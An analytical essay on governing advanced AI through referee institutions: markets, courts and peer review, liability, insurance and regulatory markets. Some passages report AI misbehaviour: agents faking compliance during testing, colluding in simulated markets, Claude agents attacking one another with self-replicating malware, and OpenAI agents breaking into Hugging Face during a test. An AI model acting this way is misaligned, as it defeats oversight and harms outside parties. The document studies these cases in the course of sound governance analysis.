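# Markets, Courts and Peer Review as Models for Governing Advanced AI

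## What markets, courts and peer review have in common

Markets, courts and scientific peer review all settle contests between people with competing interests. Sellers compete for the same buyers, litigants want opposite verdicts, and scientists compete to be first with a result or to show that somebody else's result is wrong. These institutions can work even if the participants aren't fair-minded, because each has a reason to look for the other side's mistakes and someone outside the contest decides the outcome. Several writers on AI governance propose the same arrangement, some for the companies that build the most capable AI systems and others for the systems themselves.

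Markets, courts and peer review can all be called "referee institutions", because in each, rivals contest claims under known rules and someone or something other than the rivals settles the outcome. All three have the same six parts, but the parts take different forms in a market, a court and a journal.

| Part | Market | Court | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals with opposed interests | Sellers after the same buyers | Plaintiff or prosecutor against defendant | Authors against sceptical experts and competing teams |
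| Rules known beforehand | Contract, fraud and competition law | Statutes, precedent, rules of evidence | Standards of method, editorial policy |
| Decider who is not a party | Buyers | Judge or jury | Editor, on reviewers' advice |
| Way to force evidence into the open | Labelling and disclosure law, trial use | Orders to produce documents, cross-examination | No publication without methods and results |
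| Cost for losing | Lost sales, bankruptcy | Damages, prison | Rejection, lost standing |
| Route for correcting mistakes | Buyers switch, new firms enter | Appeal, retrial | Replication, correction, retraction |

The comparison fits some of these institutions better than others. In a market, many buyers each decide what to buy, and none of them rules on which product is best. Markets are also poor at making sellers disclose evidence, since a seller can keep most of what it knows private and leave buyers to learn the rest by using the product. In peer review, a journal's editor decides only whether to publish a paper, and other scientists determine whether its claim survives by trying to repeat the work.

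Markets, courts and peer review depend heavily on their rules, because a competitor can often win in ways that benefit nobody else. Wayne Norman, an ethicist at Duke University, describes business, democratic politics, criminal law and sport as deliberately competitive institutions, and lists familiar abuses such as companies profiting by polluting, parties winning elections with lies and lawyers looking for loopholes.

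### Preparing apart, then meeting

David Brin, a scientist and novelist, gives a fuller account of the pattern in *Disputation Arenas*, a law journal article published in 2000. He identifies four "accountability arenas": science, democracy, the courts and markets. Brin writes that participants in all four pursue selfish goals, and that people have adjusted the rules over many years to reduce cheating, so that quality or truth wins much of the time.

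Each arena works in two phases. In the first, which Brin calls centrifugal, rivals prepare separately and in safety. Scientists do this in laboratories, litigants in confidential talks with their lawyers, and entrepreneurs in their companies. In the second, centripetal phase, the rivals must come back together and face one another in a courtroom, in a shop or at a scientific conference. In *David Brin on Disputation Arenas*, the economist Arnold Kling writes that in markets anyone may try to build a better mousetrap, and the ones that survive are the ones consumers buy. Brin compares the sequence to evolution, in which populations diverge while they live apart and selection acts when they meet again.

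Secrecy therefore has a proper place in a referee institution. The law protects what a client tells a lawyer, but it also compels the client to hand over documents before trial. Secrecy becomes a problem when a group never has to expose its claims to opponents. In 2000, Brin complained that this was happening on the internet, where like-minded groups gathered behind passwords and people kept repeating claims that opponents had decisively refuted. He proposed structured online debates lasting weeks or months. Each side would first have to restate the other's position accurately enough to satisfy a jury, or be disqualified.

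Brin saw that people with weak cases would have little reason to enter such an arena. To attract them, he suggested prizes, the chance to beat an opponent in public, and the shame of refusing a challenge. A court needs none of these, because a defendant who stays away can lose by default. Of the three institutions, only the court can make an unwilling party take part, since a company can stay out of a market and an author can choose not to submit a paper.

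The article offers little evidence. Brin asserts that society has avoided a thousand disasters for every one that took it by surprise, because somebody gave warning in time, but he offers no count. He also partly concedes an objection from Deborah Tannen, whose book *The Argument Culture* criticises the habit of fighting over matters that do not call for a fight. Still, the article gives a description precise enough to test an institution against.

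### Madison, Hayek and Merton

The idea is much older than Brin. In *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison argued that a government needs more than good officials. It must also give each branch the means and personal motives to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." To keep the branches independent, he wrote, the members of one should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another. He also warned that if judges depended on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". He relaxed the rule on appointments for judges, partly because the office needs special qualifications and partly because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of obligation to whoever appointed them.

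Madison's branches of government, however, defend their powers against one another without a referee, and the people are the main control on all of them. That is closer to what Brin calls reciprocal accountability, in which powerful parties hold one another to account without a single overseer. He has since proposed it for AI.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek started from the fact that no one person has all the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let them act on it together. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises and thousands of users economise on tin without knowing why. A market can thus reveal information that nobody has reported.

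Two decades later, Hayek's 1968 lecture *Der Wettbewerb als Entdeckungsverfahren* ("Competition as a Discovery Procedure") extended the point to examinations, sport and science. He said it would be absurd to hold a contest if we knew beforehand who would win. He also recognised that when a contest is worth holding, nobody already knows the right answer, so nobody can check how much of the truth the contest found. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and Hayek thought history had answered "emphatically" in favour of competition. But history is not a controlled experiment. The difficulty of checking what a contest has found is general, and it is worst when the judge knows much less than the parties.

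The standard source for science is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which sets out four norms that scientists enforce on one another. They judge all claims by the same impersonal criteria, fixed in advance. They treat findings as common property, which makes secrecy an offence. They answer to fellow experts for their conduct, which Merton called disinterestedness. They practise organised scepticism, suspending judgement until they have examined a claim against evidence and logic. BITSS's *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos*, a teaching page on research transparency, ties this last norm to peer review and to the demand that results be reproducible.

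Merton found no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He attributed the rarity of fraud in science to "rigorous policing" by competitors who can check the work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI, points out that peer review has let fraud through, so that rarity now looks doubtful. But Merton's explanation does not depend on fraud being rare. If checking keeps scientists honest, fraud should increase where checking weakens, and researchers can look for that pattern.

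### Regulators, auditors, veto holders and watchdogs

Several other offices also keep powerful parties in line, and proposals for AI often run them together with referees.

A regulator applies rules to the parties under its authority and can act without waiting for a rival to complain. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the bank supervisor as a model for overseeing AI companies. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay, and it can escalate from asking questions to issuing a warning to ordering a product frozen. An auditor has much less power. It checks one party's statements and reports what it finds, often for a fee from that party. For example, the American energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions, Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms later collapsed.

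A veto holder can stop a decision without hearing from anyone. The tribunes of ancient Rome could block decisions this way but could not govern. Madison distrusted an absolute veto even as a defence for a weak executive, because he thought the holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

Watchdogs are reporters, activists and stubborn private citizens. Brin likens them to the immune system's T-cells, each alert to a different kind of trouble. They have no formal power, so when they raise an alarm, somebody else has to act on it.

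A referee, unlike all of these, chooses between rivals who bring the dispute themselves and uncover most of each other's faults. Courts meet a stricter standard. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) observed in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* that a baseball umpire or a judge of livestock must also be impartial, but neither has to listen to argument. A court guarantees each side the chance to present proofs and reasons, so people expect its decision to be rational in a way they do not expect of a bargain or a vote. A judge who sleeps through counsel's argument has failed in the office, while a voter who sleeps through a political broadcast has done nothing wrong. Buyers, like that voter, have no duty to listen to sellers, and a bad product can still fail in the market.

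In practice the offices feed one another. A watchdog's discovery can start a lawsuit, and an auditor's report can become evidence in it.

### Three hard cases

A monopolised market keeps most of the outward features of a market, including buyers, prices, contract law and the customer's right to sue over a defective product. But without a rival, the seller loses much less by serving customers badly. Hayek called monopoly a "halfway house" between competition and central planning, since it hands the planning to an organised industry. The number of sellers alone doesn't show whether a market is competitive, however. In the 1968 lecture he allowed that a producer may earn large profits for as long as its costs stay well below those of the next best potential producer. A lone seller still faces competition if others could quickly displace it, but not if it keeps challengers out through private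 power or with a government's help.

A show trial has a prosecutor, a defendant, a published code and a severe penalty, but it lacks an independent decider, without which the other parts serve no purpose. Fuller argues that litigants take part in a judgment only by offering proofs and arguments, so the proceeding becomes a "farce" when there is no pretence that the decision rests on them. One way to identify a show trial is to ask whether any evidence could have changed the result. A predictable result, the sign suggested by Hayek's remark about contests with a known winner, is not enough, because a guilty defendant facing overwhelming evidence will also lose predictably. Even a rigged contest may have some value. Brin credits the medieval disputations between Catholic and Jewish theologians with shedding "a little light", although they were seldom fair.

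In capture, a referee comes to serve one of the parties. This is a milder version of the same failure, and the pressure often comes from outside the competition being refereed. *The Domestication of Competition*, a study of how rule-bound rivalry became central to modern societies, argues that competition works best within bounded spheres such as business, democracy and science, and that its worst distortions come when it spills beyond them, as when money interferes with politics. A company that has won fairly in the market could, for example, buy influence over the people who judge it elsewhere.

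A journal that rejects nothing may have rules, reviewers and an editor, but no author can lose. Merton described what happens when qualified peers lose control like this. Experts are tempted to abuse their authority, and pseudo-sciences appear because lay people often cannot tell genuine claims from spurious ones and the unscientific doctrine borrows the prestige of science. This case is less clear-cut than the other two, because an open archive that accepts nearly every paper does no comparable harm if everyone knows that acceptance is no sign of quality and critics then attack the papers in public. The contest then takes place after acceptance. So the six parts have to be present somewhere in the system a claim passes through, but a single venue may lack some of them.

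### Two ways to apply the pattern to AI

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a model, that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running: it starts on a schedule or a trigger, reads new information and acts, perhaps long after the person who set it up has turned to other things.

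A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later modifications, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law requires developers to adopt written governance frameworks and report safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so it is a modest example of requiring developers to disclose evidence.

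Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Usually, a human supervisor, or a model standing in for one, judges the system's outputs against a standard, and training adjusts the system to reduce deviations. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) compares this to a city without property rights or traffic laws, which therefore needs a policeman at every transaction. It explores an alternative in which the components of a system compete for resources and deviating leaves them worse off, though it claims only to reduce the need for outside oversight.

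The first way to use the pattern is to place referees over AI companies. The rivals are developers, their competitors, their customers, outside researchers and people injured by a product. They might dispute whether a model is safe to release or whether a company took reasonable care. Existing courts, markets and journals can take up such disputes, and the rivals already have opposed interests.

The second is to have AI models or agents referee one another. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that the behaviour of large populations of agents depends on the institutions around them as well as on each model, and proposes seven design principles, including criticism and correction. The paper also describes MoltJournal, a journal for autonomous research agents, and calls for experiments in which matched populations of agents work under different institutions.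 *Institutional AI* (2026) supports the same approach on the grounds that a capable agent can fake compliance during testing, so binding constraints should come from governance structures outside the agent. The same researchers have tried monitoring and sanctions on agents in simulated markets, where they measured collusion, or cooperation between parties who are meant to compete.

In this second use, where AI agents check one another, a designer has to create the opposed interests and consequences that human institutions already have. Companies compete for the same customers without anyone arranging it, but two copies of one model may have no opposed interests. It is also unclear how losing an argument would affect a model, unless its training or access to resources depends on the result. Neither use replaces the other, since a developer could have its agents check one another without any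 outsider seeing what they found.

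## The argument for governing AI this way, and the alternatives

Brin and other writers who want referee institutions for advanced AI argue mainly from history. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Rivalry under rules has restrained powerful people better than moral appeals or a single overseer.
2. It did so through features that don't depend on the rivals being human.
3. People can build institutions with the same features for AI companies and AI systems.
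4. The other ways of controlling AI are less dependable.

If all four claims are true, people should govern AI by having rivals check one another. The argument can fail at any step. For example, courts might have restrained kings but still be unable to restrain an AI whose reasoning no judge can follow. Even so, a flawed check may be worth having if every alternative is worse.

### Brin's version

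Brin applied the argument to AI in a 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He writes that "just one method ever curbed bad behavior" by thieves, kings and feudal lords. He means the rule-bound competition he had described in *Disputation Arenas*, and he admits it has never worked perfectly.

Brin argues that people usually imagine AI as the property of a few giant companies and governments, as a swarm that copies itself everywhere, or as a single all-powerful machine. He likens these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He would prefer many separate AI systems of roughly equal strength, each with a fixed identity and a reward for exposing the others' misconduct. His main reason is that AI systems will soon act too fast for humans to follow, but not too fast for other AI systems.

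A rival AI might be fast enough to notice cheating, but somebody must still decide whether its accusation is true. Brin declines to say how a court for AIs would work, though he accepts that it would need rules. In July 2023, in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) agreed with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees, and he described politics as the contest through which people find good rules.

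Brin's book *AIlien Minds* appeared in March 2026. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote an account of it, which Brin called accurate in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026). According to that account, the book combines distinct identities, mutual policing and formal disputation arenas, and argues from biology that ecosystems collapse when one organism monopolises them.

By August, Brin was calling competition under well-defined incentives "the only conceivable route to anything like a soft landing" (*AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, 2026). He cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave three Claude agents the same software project and incompatible instructions, without telling any of them about the others. Each agent assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they attacked one another with self-replicating malware. The researchers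 noted that agents lack the norms, reputations and means of recourse that moderate human groups. The experiment is good evidence that rivalry without rules can turn destructive, but it doesn't show that a referee would have stopped the agents, because they didn't have one.

### Roles, frameworks and law

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reach a similar position from the study of organisations. They say the usual way of aligning a model resembles a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, with digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies. A courtroom functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In their view, an agent's identity matters less than its ability to perform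 its role. Brin considers identity essential, because others can't punish an agent they can't recognise. The two views are compatible, since others can use an agent's identity to remember how well it performed the tasks its role defines.

Their most concrete proposal is for public bodies to run AI systems with explicit values, such as transparency and due process. These would check the systems of private companies and of other branches of government, and be checked by them in return. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might test whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they warn, the United States financial regulator will be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to police AI-assisted trading platforms. Most of this is auditing, and a court would still have to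 settle the matter if the company disputed the labour department's finding.

Evans and colleagues cite as evidence their own earlier study of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They found that these models conduct debates between different perspectives, and that the debates account for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. The finding supports the idea that argument improves reasoning, but it offers little evidence about restraint, because the voices inside one model have no separate interests to defend. A later essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), extends the idea to societies of agents that together can do more than any single model.

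The Foresight Institute, a Californian research organisation, makes the most constitutional version of this argument in its book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, starts by claiming that civilisation is already a superintelligence. Civilisation solves problems that no individual could, nobody designed its goals, and over time it has come to favour voluntary exchanges that leave each party better off. The chapter therefore recommends fitting AI systems into this framework rather than building one system to run the world. Its model is the United States Constitution. It cites the rivalry between branches that Madison defended, and the founders' decision to give each official only the power needed for the job, even if that caused some delay. The founders were trying to avoid tyranny rather than to find the best possible government.

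According to the chapter, an agent has an interest in upholding the framework if it is a small player that gains from the work of others. A company or AI system that outgrew all its rivals would therefore lose much of its reason to keep the rules.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place with little theft or violence, where people want what they have to offer, rather than compare surveys of national values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be able and law-abiding. Later, when humans have few useful skills left, they will be like retirees in a foreign country, living off their property. He argues that they will be safe if the robots keep the peace with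 humans under the same law that they use among themselves.

That leaves humans depending on what they own. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, which Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote before *Gaming the Future*, addresses the same problem and suggests gradually giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space.

A reader commented on Hanson's post that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give robots other good values too. This is a fair point, since people also have to make robots law-abiding, through training or incentives. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post responding to the Foresight book, raises a different worry. Cats are very good at getting people to feed them and pay their medical bills, yet people cooperate to spay cats, and cats have no way to influence that decision. Humans might likewise prosper under a law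 that AI systems respect, until the AI systems agree among themselves to change it.

### How well history supports the case for rivalry

Brin (2025), in *AI 'optimists' who are down on us*, writes that feudal orders ruled most continents for most of the last sixty or so centuries, wherever farming produced enough surplus for local lords to hire thugs. If so, effective rivalry under rules is rare and recent, which creates a difficulty for his argument. It may be an excellent method that few societies had the luck to discover, or it may need conditions that seldom occur, in which case a new kind of rival may not meet them either.

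Admirers of checks and balances also tend to study the places where those checks lasted. The WIRED essay finds the idea in Pericles's Funeral Oration, but oligarchs overthrew the Athenian democracy twice within thirty years of the speech. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, quotes the historian Polybius on how evenly the Roman Republic divided power between consuls, senate and popular assemblies, but Rome had an emperor about a century after Polybius died.

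The same essay uses Frederick the Great of Prussia as a warning against relying on a good ruler. Frederick believed in religious tolerance and a free press, but no institution bound his successors to his views, and Napoleon broke the Prussian state within weeks in 1806. This one defeat is weak evidence, because the wars of that period also ended the Dutch Republic and the Holy Roman Empire, two systems of divided power that the Foresight Institute recommends studying.

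England is a better case because the same country can be compared before and after the revolution of 1688. *The Enlightened Absolutists* summarises the account of the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before the revolution, the Crown changed the terms of its loans when it suited, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. Afterwards, major changes to taxes or loans needed Parliament's consent. Parliament undertook to fund the state, and a king who broke the bargain risked removal. Both sides now had a reason to comply, so the arrangement needed no outside enforcer. Other things changed in England in those years too, but this account at least offers a mechanism that can be followed step by step.

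It is less clear that people understand why such arrangements work. Several Latin American republics copied much of the United States Constitution in the nineteenth century and then lived under strongmen, so the text alone can't explain why the American system works. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* suggests that the system depends on politicians' limited ability to collude. If that is right, the feature worth copying is the difficulty of collusion. Constitutions don't list this among their provisions, and AI systems may find it easier to collude than politicians do.

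One of Brin's examples also weakens the comparison with moral appeals. He says that predators always evaded top-down codes, including Hammurabi's. But Hammurabi's code was a king's law with severe penalties, so if predators did evade it, that counts against law as well as moral appeals.

The argument begins with a broader claim than history supports. Rivalry has restrained powerful people in some states, for a few centuries, where a government could enforce rulings. Nearly all the successes had both rivals and a central power, so they are poor evidence that rivalry works better than central power.

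### Whether the method carries over to AI

The premise that the rivals needn't be human matters mainly when the rivals are AI systems. AI companies are still run by people, who fear lawsuits and lost customers as people in other businesses do.

Hanson's companion post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look and behave very differently. The parties need only be similar enough to use these methods. *Welcome New Players* favours the same approach but gives a reason for doubt. People feel shame when they break rules, and they are bad at hiding their motives. The chapter attributes much of civilisation's stability to the limits on human fakery, and calls the prospect of agents that could fake without limit "frightening". On that view, courts and markets work partly because of these human traits, and may work differently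 if AIs take people's roles in them.

The second and third premises therefore depend on several conditions. The rivals must have opposed interests and must not be able to cooperate easily to defeat the check's purpose. Someone must be able to obtain the evidence and understand it. A ruling must come before the harm is irreversible, and the loser must obey it. History can't establish whether these conditions hold for AI, and the answers may well differ between companies and AI systems.

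### Good values and state approval

The last premise, that the alternatives are less dependable, needs each of them in its best form.

Good values trained into an AI system guide it even when nobody is watching and when no rule covers the case, which no court can do. The Foresight Institute itself observes that no contract can cover every situation, and that people fill the gaps from a shared culture. *How do you tell a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, accepts that trade between parties with different values is useful, but points out that a person would gain much more if the whole world economy sincerely wished to please them. Even a system of rivals benefits from honest participants, which is presumably why Evans and colleagues would give their government auditors explicit values.

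Brin (2026) doubts that teaching will work on minds that find "innumerable counterexamples" to good conduct in their training data. *Welcome New Players* adds that people have disagreed about values since the beginning of philosophy, so it is unclear whose values a system should learn. A second objection is to the developer's power over the model, so better training wouldn't answer it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution that sets out Claude's values, and can rewrite it at will. Lawfare likewise notes that such documents are not written through a democratic process, and that no independent body settles disputes over what they mean.

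State approval before release gives an outsider power over the company. Its main advantage is that a licensing body can stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it, whereas a court usually acts only after an injured person sues, and a market reacts only after customers are disappointed. *The Enlightened Absolutists* points out that democratic societies don't let drug companies decide alone which medicines are safe enough to sell, or let nuclear operators set their own safety standards. It argues that AI developers should seek outside approval once their models pass set levels of capability.

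Brin replies that legislation needs political attention and consensus, moves at human speed, and gives every country and company a reason to opt out. Events in the United States partly support him. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, reported in late September that a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled in Washington, although states and cities were taking new action. Another weakness, which *The Enlightened Absolutists* concedes, is that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate the most capable models. But slowness also counts against courts and peer review. If humans can't keep up with AI, human referees can't either, so Brin's objection applies to all of his proposal except the part in which AI systems check one another.

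### Halting development, or putting one body in charge

Hanson compared robots to immigrants in order to argue for letting in the law-abiding ones. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, uses the same comparison to argue for a strict border. A power that people can't comprehend still rules them even if it is benevolent, and humanity has no obligation to create beings that might replace or govern it. If the conditions for refereeing AI don't hold, a halt at least avoids relying on them.

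The standard precedent is the 1975 Asilomar moratorium on recombinant genetics. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity* says it worked for almost half a century, when the important players were few, known to one another, transparent and mature. A 2017 conference at the same venue tried to repeat the success for AI, but the article says none of those conditions still applied. That is somewhat overstated, since only a few companies can train the most capable models. But those companies are rivals in different countries, and each can suspect the others of continuing in secret. The article quotes the computer scientist Yaser Abu-Mostafa as saying that only the good guys will obey a moratorium.

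The same distrust is an argument for central coordination. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) drew lessons from 43 role-playing games about the future of AI, in which races between developers made the world less stable and international cooperation proved crucial. Such games show how players expect leaders to behave, not how leaders actually behave. Still, they suggest that competitors who expose one another's errors may also rush one another into making them, a risk that the case for rivalry tends to leave out.

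Some people would go further and hand control to one AI system. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why Politics are Important to Less Wrong* imagines a "hands-off AI overlord" that prevents catastrophes such as nuclear winter and leaves humans to argue about everything else. The usual objection is that central planning fails, as it did in the Soviet Union. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* answers that a shared goal doesn't require central planning. Companies that pay their staff in shares, for example, give everyone the same aim and, if anything, direct staff less closely. The post also rejects the Foresight authors' view that people must prevent a single world power "at all costs"; its author would rather live under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead.

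That preference is reasonable if extinction is the likely alternative, but a single power has its own dangers. If it went wrong, nobody would be left to correct it. Foresight argues that powerful positions attract people who want power, and that any state which believes a rival is about to gain control of the world has a reason to attack first, even if the belief is false. This second danger applies mainly when one side races ahead, and less to a body that rival states set up together. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, thinks automation will make seizing power much easier, because leaders will need fewer people to cooperate with them.

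### Combining referees with the alternatives

Few of these writers rely on one method. Brin rejects regulation only as a solution "all by itself", and his competing AI systems would work under rules set through politics. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, military AI from several suppliers, oversight by several branches of government, and enough transparency for outsiders to notice new risks. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, accepts that civilisation needs defences against dangerous technology, but wants many parties to monitor and cross-check whoever runs those defences.

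*Cooperation with and between AGIs* considers whether developers could build many AI systems that each approximate human values with some random mistakes, so that the mistakes would cancel out when the systems reached agreement. The post calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect the mistakes to be mostly independent. It concludes that checks between AI systems would at best leave humans in a precarious position, and gives a 50 per cent chance that the engineer Eric Drexler's proposals against collusion would allow enough time to find something more stable.

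Brin's argument doesn't fully support his claim that only rivalry can work. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that training, licensing and central control all give somebody the power to make a serious mistake, and that a rival with access to the evidence may catch it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* suggests a small version of this for Anthropic. An outside board of five to seven members would see the company's safety evaluations and internal deliberations, and could delay any release for 90 days pending independent review. Employees could trigger the delay by petition, so the people who know the models best wouldn't have to persuade their managers first.

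## Markets: buyers, liability, insurers and paid auditors

A company that makes a false claim about its product can lose money in several ways. Customers who learn the truth buy elsewhere. Investors sell its shares, so it raises less money if it issues more. Injured people sue for damages, and an insurer that pays the damages raises the company's premium. Only the lawsuit requires a ruling that the company lied, but all of these losses depend on someone discovering that the claim was false.

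The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the penalty. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argued that sellers keep their promises when repeat business is worth more to them than the gain from cheating once. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping tests it claims to have run, but would lose $50 million in future profit if customers found out. Cheating pays unless the chance of discovery is above one in five.

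Financial markets reward people for raising that chance. A short-seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, profiting if the price has fallen. In September 2020 one such firm, Hindenburg Research, reported that the truck maker Nikola had filmed a prototype rolling down a hill and let viewers think it was driving under its own power. Nikola's shares fell, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. President Trump pardoned him in 2025, after the company had gone bankrupt.

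Markets do much less for people who aren't customers. METR, a third-party evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI's customers still got the service they had paid for, so they had no direct reason to leave.

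Markets also fail when buyers can't judge quality. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof showed how this can drive good products out. Suppose half the products are well tested, and buyers would pay $120 for those and $80 for the others but can't tell them apart. Buyers will then offer about $100. If a well-tested product costs $110 to make, careful sellers lose money and leave, and the price drops to $80. Protection against a rare catastrophe is especially hard to judge, because a customer can use a model for years without learning whether it has that protection.

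Finally, a customer can punish a seller only by switching to a better one. Few companies build frontier models, and if they all skip the same test, customers cannot switch to one that runs it.

### A precaution that isn't worth buying

Liability is meant to deal with harm to outsiders, since people can sue a company without being its customers. But it works only up to the amount the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell (1986) called this the "judgment proof problem".

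Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm by one percentage point. It is worth $1 billion to society (1 per cent of $100 billion), which is twenty times its cost. But if the developer can pay at most $2 billion before it goes bankrupt, it can't lose more than that, whatever a court awards. The precaution is then worth only $20 million to the developer (1 per cent of $2 billion), so the developer won't spend $50 million on it.

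In this example, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $5 billion at stake. The example also assumes that the victims always win. If they had only an even chance of proving their case, the precaution would be worth $10 million to the developer.

The largest developers can pay more than $2 billion. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost $1.5 billion. But a large enough harm would still exceed what these developers could pay. If a company could pay $50 billion and its model might do $5 trillion of damage, cutting the probability of that damage by one percentage point would be worth $50 billion to society but only $500 million to the company.

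Compulsory insurance could close much of the gap. Suppose the developer in the first example must have $100 billion of cover before releasing its model. The precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $1 billion. If the insurer passes on even a tenth of that as a lower premium, the developer saves $100 million on insurance. The precaution costs only $50 million, so the developer buys it.

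This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer took the precaution and can estimate how much it helps. Otherwise the premium is the same whether or not the developer takes it, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because somebody else pays for the accident. The insurer must also have enough money to pay for the accident, because an insurer with $2 billion has the same incentives as a developer with $2 billion.

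American nuclear power is a partial model for insuring AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that operator's coverage, all the operators contribute. Each operator therefore has a reason to watch its competitors, because their carelessness can cost it money. A similar pool for AI would give developers the same reason. But the act also caps the total that operators owe, so they would not pay the full cost of the very worst accidents.

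### How insurers treat AI risk in 2026

Insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI risk. In August, Jergler wrote in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that they appeared to be preparing to exclude it from their policies. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people, and professional liability policies, which cover bad work, according to Lucas in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026). Most of the businesses affected had not checked their cover.

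Many other policies don't mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, where this omission could leave insurers and customers disputing claims after damage has occurred.

The liability example depends on insurers charging careful companies less, but an insurer that excludes a risk treats careful and careless companies alike. Exclusions might still have some effect through buyers, because a business that knows it must bear the cost of an AI system's mistakes has a reason to choose the system more carefully or demand that the developer cover its losses. Anthropic disclosed in its October share filing that it has given unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses. It also disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement, and warned that a catastrophic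 AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

That warning is a problem for any plan that relies on compulsory insurance. If no group of insurers can supply $100 billion in cover, requiring that much would in effect ban the product, while a lower requirement would leave part of the gap open.

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers also need the state, because they can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is responsible for which harms. They add that much of this law already exists, since developers owe a duty of reasonable care and people are suing them over chatbots' part in cases of self-harm. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants government to help build an insurance market, though mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. That aim can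 conflict with using insurance to restrain developers, because cheap cover speeds up adoption, but careless developers are restrained only if they have to pay high premiums.

### Regulatory markets, step by step

A regulatory market tries to create paid inspectors without waiting for insurers. Gillian Hadfield, a law and policy professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first published the idea in 2019. Clark's employer is one of the companies the scheme would regulate. In the current version, Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two weaknesses of existing regulation. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and when they leave the details to industry, private companies end up making choices about values that belong to the public. Their scheme splits the work:

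1. The government sets the result it wants. This may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or charities, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the result. The government licenses several of them.
3. Every company in the field must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but may choose which one and may switch.
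4. The private regulator decides how to get the result. It can write rules, run tests, inspect data and, with the government's authority, fine its clients.
5. The government audits what each regulator's clients actually do, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete on price and convenience but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to set the level of protection. The hope is that investors will fund new inspection tools if customers must buy them. Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at inventing such tools, and cite an estimate that only 2 per cent of AI research concerns safety.

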